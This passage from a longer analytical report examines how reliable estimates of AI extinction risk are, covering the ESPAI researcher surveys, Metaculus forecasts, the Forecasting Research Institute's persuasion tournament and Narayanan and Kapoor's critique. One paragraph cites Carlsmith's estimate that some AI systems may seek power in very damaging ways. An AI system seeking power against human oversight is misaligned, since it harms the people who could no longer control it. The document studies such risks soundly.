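| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% | 51% |
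| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% | 41% |

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than those asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first and so must be at least as likely. In 2022 the gap could have been chance, since both groups were small, but it appeared again in 2023 among nearly 2,000 people. Psychologists call this kind of error the conjunction fallacy. A more specific story can seem more likely than the general one that includes it, probably because it is easier to imagine.

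The medians make the gap look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of a group answers 10% or more. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question and 51% of respondents to the control question gave such answers, so a difference of four percentage points doubled the median.

In 2023 the same respondents put an average of 9% on the extremely bad outcome when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, but 14% to 19% on extinction or disempowerment when they gave a single probability. The first figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" is a broader category and the question assumes that the machines get built. One likely reason it was lower is that people dividing up 100% have to leave room for the good outcomes.

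### What "half of researchers" leaves out

In 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers give a 10% chance of extinction from AI. This claim comes from a survey question about losing control of AI, to which the median answer was 10%. An accurate version would be that at least half of the 162 people who answered the question put at least a 10% chance on extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

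The short version omits "disempowerment", which may account for much of the probability. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists this among the survey's main limitations. She says some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction, and there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of what they had in mind. The short version also omits the effect of the question's wording, since the group that answered the more general question gave a median of only 5%.

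The 48% figure supports the claim less than it appears to, because it comes from the question with five outcomes. That question gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad result, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build it, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, sees only a 5% chance of that outcome happening this way.

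Sceptics can also make the claim sound baseless by saying that the 81 people are only about 2% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted. That is misleading because most of the others never saw the question. Respondents were assigned to questions at random, so the small size of the group makes the result less precise but does not in itself bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way, which is small compared with the other problems. Grace has answered the complaint about small subsamples by saying that about 95% of respondents answered one of the three extinction questions. That was true in 2023, when there were 2,637 such answers, but in 2022 there were only 311, from 42% of respondents.

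### Why the dates depend on the question

The 2022 respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060. AI Impacts asked each respondent for three estimates, such as the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and fitted a smooth curve to them. It then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That year may not match any respondent's view. For example, if one respondent is sure that the technology will be feasible by 2035 and another is sure that it won't be feasible before 2100, the average stays at 50% from 2035 to 2100.

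A separate random group answered a question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two forecasts have been more than 60 years apart in every edition that Grace and colleagues report. They ought to be close, since occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

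| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why answers about tasks and occupations differed. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have pictured physical work, or the time employers would take to adopt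 the machines, although they were told to consider only what was feasible.

Even with the definition fixed, the forecast depends on how AI Impacts asks the question. It gave half the respondents probabilities and asked for the years, and gave the other half years and asked for the probabilities. In 2023 the first group expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years (2040), and the second in 34 years (2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

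That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. The move is probably still real, because AI Impacts used the same blend in both years and also found a clear shift among respondents who were given probabilities. An official could therefore learn more from the change than from either date. The forecast had hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years in about 14 months. But a delegate who cited the 2022 forecast at Bletchley Park in November, when it was still the latest available, was citing a view that a similar group of researchers no longer held.

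### Who answered and who stayed away

A survey with a 17% response rate could have a large non-response bias, meaning that the people who answered differ in their views from those who didn't. Researchers who feared AI may have been keener to take part. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the rate is ordinary. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with lower rates for surveys sent to more people, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and others got 4%.

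This shows that AI Impacts recruited respondents competently, but it is weak evidence about bias. A survey with few responses can be accurate if the people who ignore it think like the people who answer, and a high response rate doesn't make a survey of an unusual group representative. For example, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists a survey with a 56% response rate that went to researchers at organisations that specialise in AI safety and governance.

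For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. These large differences would skew the results only if the groups held different views, and mostly they didn't. The median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5% in both industry and academia. About 59% of the highly cited researchers gave that outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

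Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had raised the point about seniority in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who have less email to answer. She was right that senior researchers respond less, but there is little sign in the data that this changed the result. Her other objection, that AI Impacts invited no one on the basis of work at FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics, is harder to answer. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 held much the same views as those from NeurIPS and ICML, but none of the four specialises in ethics. The survey therefore covers people who publish technical AI research, a narrower group than "AI experts".

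No one can tell from public information whether people declined the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the 2023 questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Grace knows of a few similar cases. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only twelve did, including two whose reasons included wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

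Grace's best reply is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had at most discussed the subject a few times. They are unlikely to have spent fifteen minutes on a survey because AI frightened them, and few would have recognised the organisers' names. If alarmed researchers had produced the headline figure, this group's median should have been lower.

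This is good evidence, though slightly muddled by two conflicting tables in the journal article. One shows that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. The other gives a median of 5% for those who had "thought more", apparently on the same question. They cannot both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median is also above 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave at least 10%. Grace's reply does not depend on which table is right, because both are consistent with a median of 5% among people who had thought little.

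The bigger limitation is that the reply, like most of Grace's case, uses data from 2023. AI Impacts has published no comparison of respondents with non-respondents for 2022. When it discussed the results in March 2023, it referred readers to a check from 2016. In addition, 27% of respondents gave up partway through in 2022, compared with 5% in 2023. In the FAQ, Grace calculates that the 2023 medians would still be 5% if everyone who left early had been less worried than everyone who stayed. Under the same assumption for 2022, when 202 people left and 536 finished, the median for the whole group would be the answer now at about the 31st percentile among those who finished. That answer is probably below 5%, and perhaps far below.

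There is no reason to think that dropouts followed such an extreme pattern. The 2023 edition, which had hardly any dropouts, produced the same medians on all three questions that the two editions shared. But this evidence was not available until January 2024, so critics who called the 2022 sample unrepresentative during 2023 had a fair objection that AI Impacts could not yet answer well.

Answers to the five-outcome question are a reason to take the objection seriously. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to the extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers may have become less worried, but their answers to the direct extinction questions hardly changed. Perhaps the 2022 respondents who finished the survey were slightly more pessimistic than the rest. The published results don't show which explanation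 is right.

### The organisers' connections

Grace and colleagues received funding for the project from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from Open Philanthropy, which also supported Epoch and Metaculus. Critics told Scientific American that AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity, may have influenced how it framed the questions.

Grace responds in the AI Impacts FAQ that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little incentive to please any one funder. She adds that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on paying respondents, to reduce bias, and then bias the survey on purpose. In 2022 she also tested whether the organisers' names attracted sympathetic researchers, by sending invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, MIRI and AI Impacts, or with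 no logo. Before reminders, 8% or 9% of recipients responded to each version. She was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the same time, so she does not present this as a careful experiment.

None of this fully answers the critics, because honest organisers can still choose questions that reflect their own interests. Dietterich objected that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. The five-outcome question, which produced the 48% figure, does require that assumption, but the direct extinction questions do not. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the survey and regretted it, complained that the questions don't specify how extinction would come about. He is mostly right, and the omission matters, because naming even a vague mechanism, as the control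 question did, raised the answers.

The choice of topics was less one-sided than these complaints suggest. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. In 2022 it asked how far people's worries about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and about 59% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The same group gave a median probability of 5% or 10% for human extinction or disempowerment.

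### What a researcher's guess is worth

Even if the sample represents the field perfectly, the answers show only what AI researchers say when asked for a probability, and it is doubtful how much that tells us about the risk. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doesn't think most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to justify their answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and cite research in which experts of many kinds forecast poorly.

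The answers support this doubt. A small change in wording moved the expected date by decades, and respondents rated a more specific route to extinction as more likely than a general one. Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematics. In July 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are much easier than research, but the result was an early sign that respondents had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

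Critics have also suggested that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller, because they have no practice with tiny probabilities. Grace points out that someone who means one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny risks too. Her argument is persuasive, but 5% may still be a conventional way of writing "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while the expected arrival of the technology moved 14 years closer. Careful estimates would probably have changed at least a little.

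Grace's best defence of the sample is that people who had hardly thought about advanced AI gave the same 5% median as respondents overall, which suggests that worried researchers did not distort the result. But this also means that the 5% reflects little study of the question. Respondents' knowledge of today's systems gives their answers some value, but they were largely answering a question about the long-run fate of humanity without having studied it. Those who had thought about the question a lot or a great deal gave a somewhat higher median, 9%. They may have learned something that the others hadn't, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

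The objection to the survey's small subsamples is weak. The suspicion that worried researchers skewed the median was reasonable for 2022 but is weak for 2023. The sensitivity of the answers to wording and the respondents' lack of forecasting skill are serious problems, and Grace concedes both. These problems undermine any use of the survey that needs an exact probability or date, such as a calculation of how much a government should spend to avert extinction. They matter much less for the claim that many technical researchers think a catastrophe is possible, because 58% of respondents in 2023 gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and no plausible correction for bias would reduce that share to a tiny minority.

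### Other surveys of researchers

A lower estimate was also available in 2023. In a June 2022 paper, Baobao Zhang and others reported on a 2019 survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. According to Grace and colleagues, 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, a slightly higher rate than in the ESPAI. Respondents considered the same five long-run outcomes as in the ESPAI and gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2%. Opposing agendas can't explain the difference, since Zhang had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI. A steady rise in worry can't explain it either, since the ESPAI median was already 5% in 2016. The two surveys did not use identical questions, and the gap between 2% and 5% is a fair indication of how precise such figures are.

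The NLP Community Metasurvey (Julian Michael and others, 2022) asked researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the field closest to chatbots, whether they agreed with a series of statements. One was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed, and that 327 of a target population of 6,323, or about 5%, took part.

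This seems to conflict with the ESPAI, since someone who puts 5% on human extinction ought to find a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, yet most of the linguists did not. The time limit and the different field may explain part of this, and the format probably matters too. A person who thinks the risk is small can disagree with a statement, whereas a question that asks for a percentage invites a small positive number. A politician could cite one survey to say that most researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, or the other to say that most researchers reject the idea of an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

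For a third survey, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors in 2023 how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Some 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, and 17% were pessimistic. This is more consistent with the ESPAI than it seems, because 68% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 also thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of that 68% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the same period, experts in a forecasting tournament (described in the next section) gave median estimates of a few percent.

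### The price of being ready

AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expected dates moved closer again. AI Impacts calls this edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 edition had 1,198 more respondents. In an FAQ that AI Impacts posted on 31 October 2025, Grace still described the results as coming soon.

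AI Impacts published the 2022 results on 4 August, the day after the survey closed, in a write-up that Grace later called terse. The 2023 results took about three months to appear as a preprint and two years to appear in a journal. Grace defends early release by arguing that survey results about AI are much more interesting sooner than later. She also notes that the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research had published the nearly identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had in effect already examined the method.

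The 2022 figures were available when politicians and journalists started looking for them because the survey was published quickly. That speed also meant the 2022 edition had a quarter as many respondents as the next one, far more dropouts and no published check on who had not taken part. Later results supported its median estimates for extinction but moved its best-known date by 13 years. Most of the doubt about the wording and most of the spread of opinion remained.

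## Prediction platforms, forecasting tournaments and the dispute over probabilities

The researchers who answered the ESPAI gave their estimates once, and nobody scored those estimates for accuracy. Prediction platforms and forecasting tournaments do score forecasts, and they let people revise them after hearing other views. This works well for elections and other events that resolve within a year or two. It is much less clear that it works for human extinction by 2100, because no one can check those forecasts in time to learn from them.

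### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and submit forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* points out that the site is not a prediction market, where people buy and sell bets. Its headline figure, the "community prediction", is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus has also calculated a second figure, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for common biases.

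Giving recent forecasts more weight stops old ones from dominating after the people who made them have lost interest in a question. But many newcomers, perhaps drawn by a famous product launch, can then shift the figure even if few earlier forecasters have changed their minds.

To reward honesty, a site needs a "proper" scoring rule, under which people can expect their best score when they report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that fails, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80% likely. If she reports 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she reports 100%, her expected score is 0.8, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

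Metaculus uses the logarithm of the probability instead. If she honestly says 80%, her expected score is −0.50, which is better than the −0.54 she could expect from saying 90%. If she says 100% and the event doesn't happen, her score is minus infinity. Metaculus compares forecasters' results with chance, in its Baseline score, and with other users' results.

The Metaculus community does well on ordinary questions. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A reader commenting on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the community prediction's score as 0.127 across all questions, about what a forecaster would get by giving 85% to each of twenty events and seeing seventeen happen. The average can include only questions with known answers, so it leaves out every forecast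 about AI in 2050 or 2100.

### The "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus's "weakly general" question asks when someone will devise, test and announce a single system that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in a text conversation;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
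- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified". In the wording quoted in researcher Andy Matuschak's notes, this means it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress in the game. This requirement excludes a collection of specialised programs offered through a single interface.

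The question describes all these tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person, but a system that can do them need not match such a person at anything else. People pass these tests because they have general ability. A developer could instead take an ordinary language model and train it further on exam questions, pronoun puzzles and the game. The resulting system might meet every criterion and still be unable to do most office jobs.

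The criteria can also make the date too late. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent looks for the system's weaknesses. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market on the same question, one participant bet against it because of the video game and the "unified" rule. Neither requirement has much to do with governments' concerns, and AI companies have little commercial reason to meet them.

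The Metaculus median has moved back by nearly three years. It was 18 October 2025 when the play-money market opened, May 2027 when 1,663 people had answered, and 23 August 2028 in July 2026, when about 1,800 had answered. The question was still open then, a year after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is far harder than the SAT. A politician who heard only that forecasters expected "general AI" by a certain year would have had little idea what they were forecasting.

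### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve long-range forecasts by having superforecasters and subject experts argue with each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had records of accuracy on questions that resolved within about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats. The institute published the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in July 2023, less than four months before the Bletchley summit.

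Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, was one of the organisers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022), a paper from before the tournament, explains why the usual tournament format doesn't suit existential risk. Forecasters get feedback too slowly, early signs of how the distant future will turn out are hard to find, and nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

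For years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own estimates and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, scoring better the closer these predictions were. The hope is that if forecasters expect the others to work hard and get near the truth, the best way to predict the others' answers is to work out the truth themselves. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued written rationales. Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and rationales in teams.

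Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
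| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight for extinction by 2100 and by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030. Estimates also varied widely within the groups. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median expert said 6% and the median superforecaster said 1%.

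People who argued that AI was a priority could still use the lower figures. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but thought nuclear weapons only about a fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction. The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed greatly about how large the risk from AI was.

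All these figures may depend on the format of the question. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting below the announcement, said that this surprised the team but expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could change the medians a lot.

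### Why so few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that the groups would persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, report that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were methodically revising their estimates to fit the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

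Participants gave more ordinary reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the arguments over too many questions. He wrote afterwards that he would rather have concentrated on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Others, commenting on the announcement, recalled being in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for a reply. By the end, 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

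The debate consisted mostly of slow written comments between strangers. The lack of agreement is therefore weaker evidence that argument can't settle the dispute than it would be after months of careful debate.

The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The 3% median therefore does not measure the same thing as the ESPAI, even though the numbers are similar.

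Some of the disagreement was about timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. For extinction by 2200 the figures were 3% and 7%, so the experts' estimate fell from six times the superforecasters' to little more than twice. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. A policy-maker who reads only the figures for 2100 may wrongly conclude that these sceptics see no danger at all.

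The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reports in *The Extinction Tournament* that the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that they mostly kept their estimates. He also reports that Metaculus users' estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and July 2023. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results.

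### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, out of 172 in the tournament. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

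| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong about AI, but they had no such advantage when all 38 questions were taken together. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. They forecast far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no advantage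 over extending the trend.

In 2022, the experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more about the pace of AI progress. But the groups disagreed mainly about danger. According to a passage from the tournament report that Alexander reproduces, an expected stall in AI progress was not the superforecasters' main reason for doubting the risk. An official who now expects faster progress therefore still has to decide whether that progress would be dangerous.

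Humanity's survival to 2100 would give almost no reason to prefer either group's forecasts. The experts gave survival a probability of about 97%, and the superforecasters gave it 99.6%, which is only 1.03 times as high.

The institute also tested whether participants who were more accurate on short-run questions were more or less worried about extinction, and found correlations close to zero. Neither side can therefore use short-run accuracy to support its view, though the result rests on 38 questions and on participants whose accuracy differed little. Forecasting skill may still help people judge long-term risk, but the tournament has not yet identified whose judgement to trust.

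Reciprocal scores had seemed to favour the sceptics. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts put it at 0.24%, though the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters are a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

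Other questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

In July 2024 two computer scientists at Princeton University argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such figures at all (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). They accept that people may assign probabilities to unique events, and they do not object to forecasts of AI risk as academic work or as help for companies. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that "a forecaster feels that it's 3%" is not a reason a sceptic has to accept. They think a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but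 that none of these works for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They grant that this case differs from others only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class and forecasters have managed to predict some quite unusual political events.

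The tournament gives this step some support. Alexander observed that the two groups gave similar answers on questions with a long record, such as climate change and declarations of health emergencies, but diverged on things that had never happened. If reference classes constrained the forecasts for AI, the two groups should have been closer together. But the lack of a good reference class is a reason for a wide range of estimates, not a reason to prefer zero to 3%.

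A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI has no equivalent law, though Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar and the institute cite, comes closer than most because it breaks the risk into steps. He estimates a 65% chance that the technology will be feasible by 2070, 80% that there will be strong incentives to deploy it, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 65% that some systems will then seek power in very damaging ways. Multiplied together, these give about 14%.

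The structure of Carlsmith's estimate helps readers see where they disagree with him, but each input is still a judgement. Someone who halves all four inputs gets less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this differs in kind from the asteroid calculation, where most of the inputs are measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about forecasters' track records is their most original and the most open to question. They imagine a perfect forecaster, F, and another, G, who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. G will badly overestimate one-in-a-million risks. But if the true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one event in a hundred falls in the range where G goes wrong, and her errors barely affect her score. They calculate that being 95% sure that F comes out ahead would take about a hundred million forecasts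 with logarithmic scoring and about a trillion with Brier scores. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

The calculation shows that overall scores are a poor test of this skill. A much more efficient test is to look only at the events to which G gave 1%. In the same thought experiment, their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about 20 out of 4,000 such events would happen instead of the 40 that G's forecasts imply. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. Thousands of long-shot forecasts are therefore enough to detect the error, although telling one in ten thousand from one in a million would take far more. But an evaluator can't test whether skill on other rare events carries over to AI. This is the reference-class problem again, and most of the essay's case depends on it.

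Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is unlimited, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of her range. This last point is weaker than the others because, as they say in a footnote, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which is far above the lower figure but is also the correct number for a cost-benefit analysis.

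Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the people who call for restrictions must carry the burden of proof, so they leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if no one can estimate the risk.

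### What each side would let a government do

Some replies to the essay miss its point, which is that a government can't justify coercion by pointing to people's degrees of belief. The podcast Doom Debates, for example, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), called the essay a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, the view that a probability expresses a person's degree of belief. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that people have degrees of belief.

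A better reply is that governments can't avoid guessing. A minister who leaves AI unregulated because extinction is "speculative" has treated the risk as too small to matter, and her guess is harder to criticise because she hasn't stated it. This is a good reason to write estimates down, though it doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. A minister can also choose measures that make sense under many different estimates.

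Stated ranges are useful for finding such measures. In a discussion on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk argues that such a probability matters only in relation to specific decisions, and that people should first settle what level of risk would change each decision. Suppose officials agree that a risk of extinction by 2100 above 0.1% justifies a reporting rule, and that only a risk above 2% justifies a halt to development. The tournament's two medians, 0.38% and 3%, are both high enough to justify the reporting rule, so officials don't need to know which group is right. Only the higher median justifies a halt, so to decide on one, officials would have to resolve a disagreement that remained after four months of argument.

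This approach still leaves out how much a policy would reduce the risk. Another reader of the essay noted that officials need to know this and can't learn it from a single probability of extinction, which already includes some guess about what governments and companies will do. Analysts can describe a world in which nobody acts on asteroids or carbon emissions, but this is much harder for AI because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, in order to sell them.

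Defenders of forecasting can also argue that a good short-run record is at least some evidence of skill. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about AI milestones, where outcomes arrive often enough to test forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Such forecasts could help a government decide when to prepare for new capabilities. For extinction, the tournament's near-zero correlations leave the argument with little support for now.

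The meaning of a milestone forecast depends on how the question defines the milestone. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, because the question defines parity by performance in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this definition too weak to mean much for policy and would prefer forecasts of effects on jobs or military spending.

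Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can use milestone forecasts for lower-stakes decisions, such as preparing for economic disruption. For extinction risk, they favor policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development or the open release of models. They also want forecasters to publish their reasoning, and praise the tournament for doing so. They say policy-makers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' average answers, which would rule out most uses of the ESPAI.

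The tournament's organisers claim less for their numbers than this dispute might suggest. Karger and colleagues think their methods could inform high-stakes debates but acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict unprecedented events. Hadshar and the institute say it is "unclear" what the forecasts tell us about AI risk, and that the right response also depends on whether extra effort would help and how much people already spend. None of them proposes that a government calculate a budget from the 0.38% or 3% figure.

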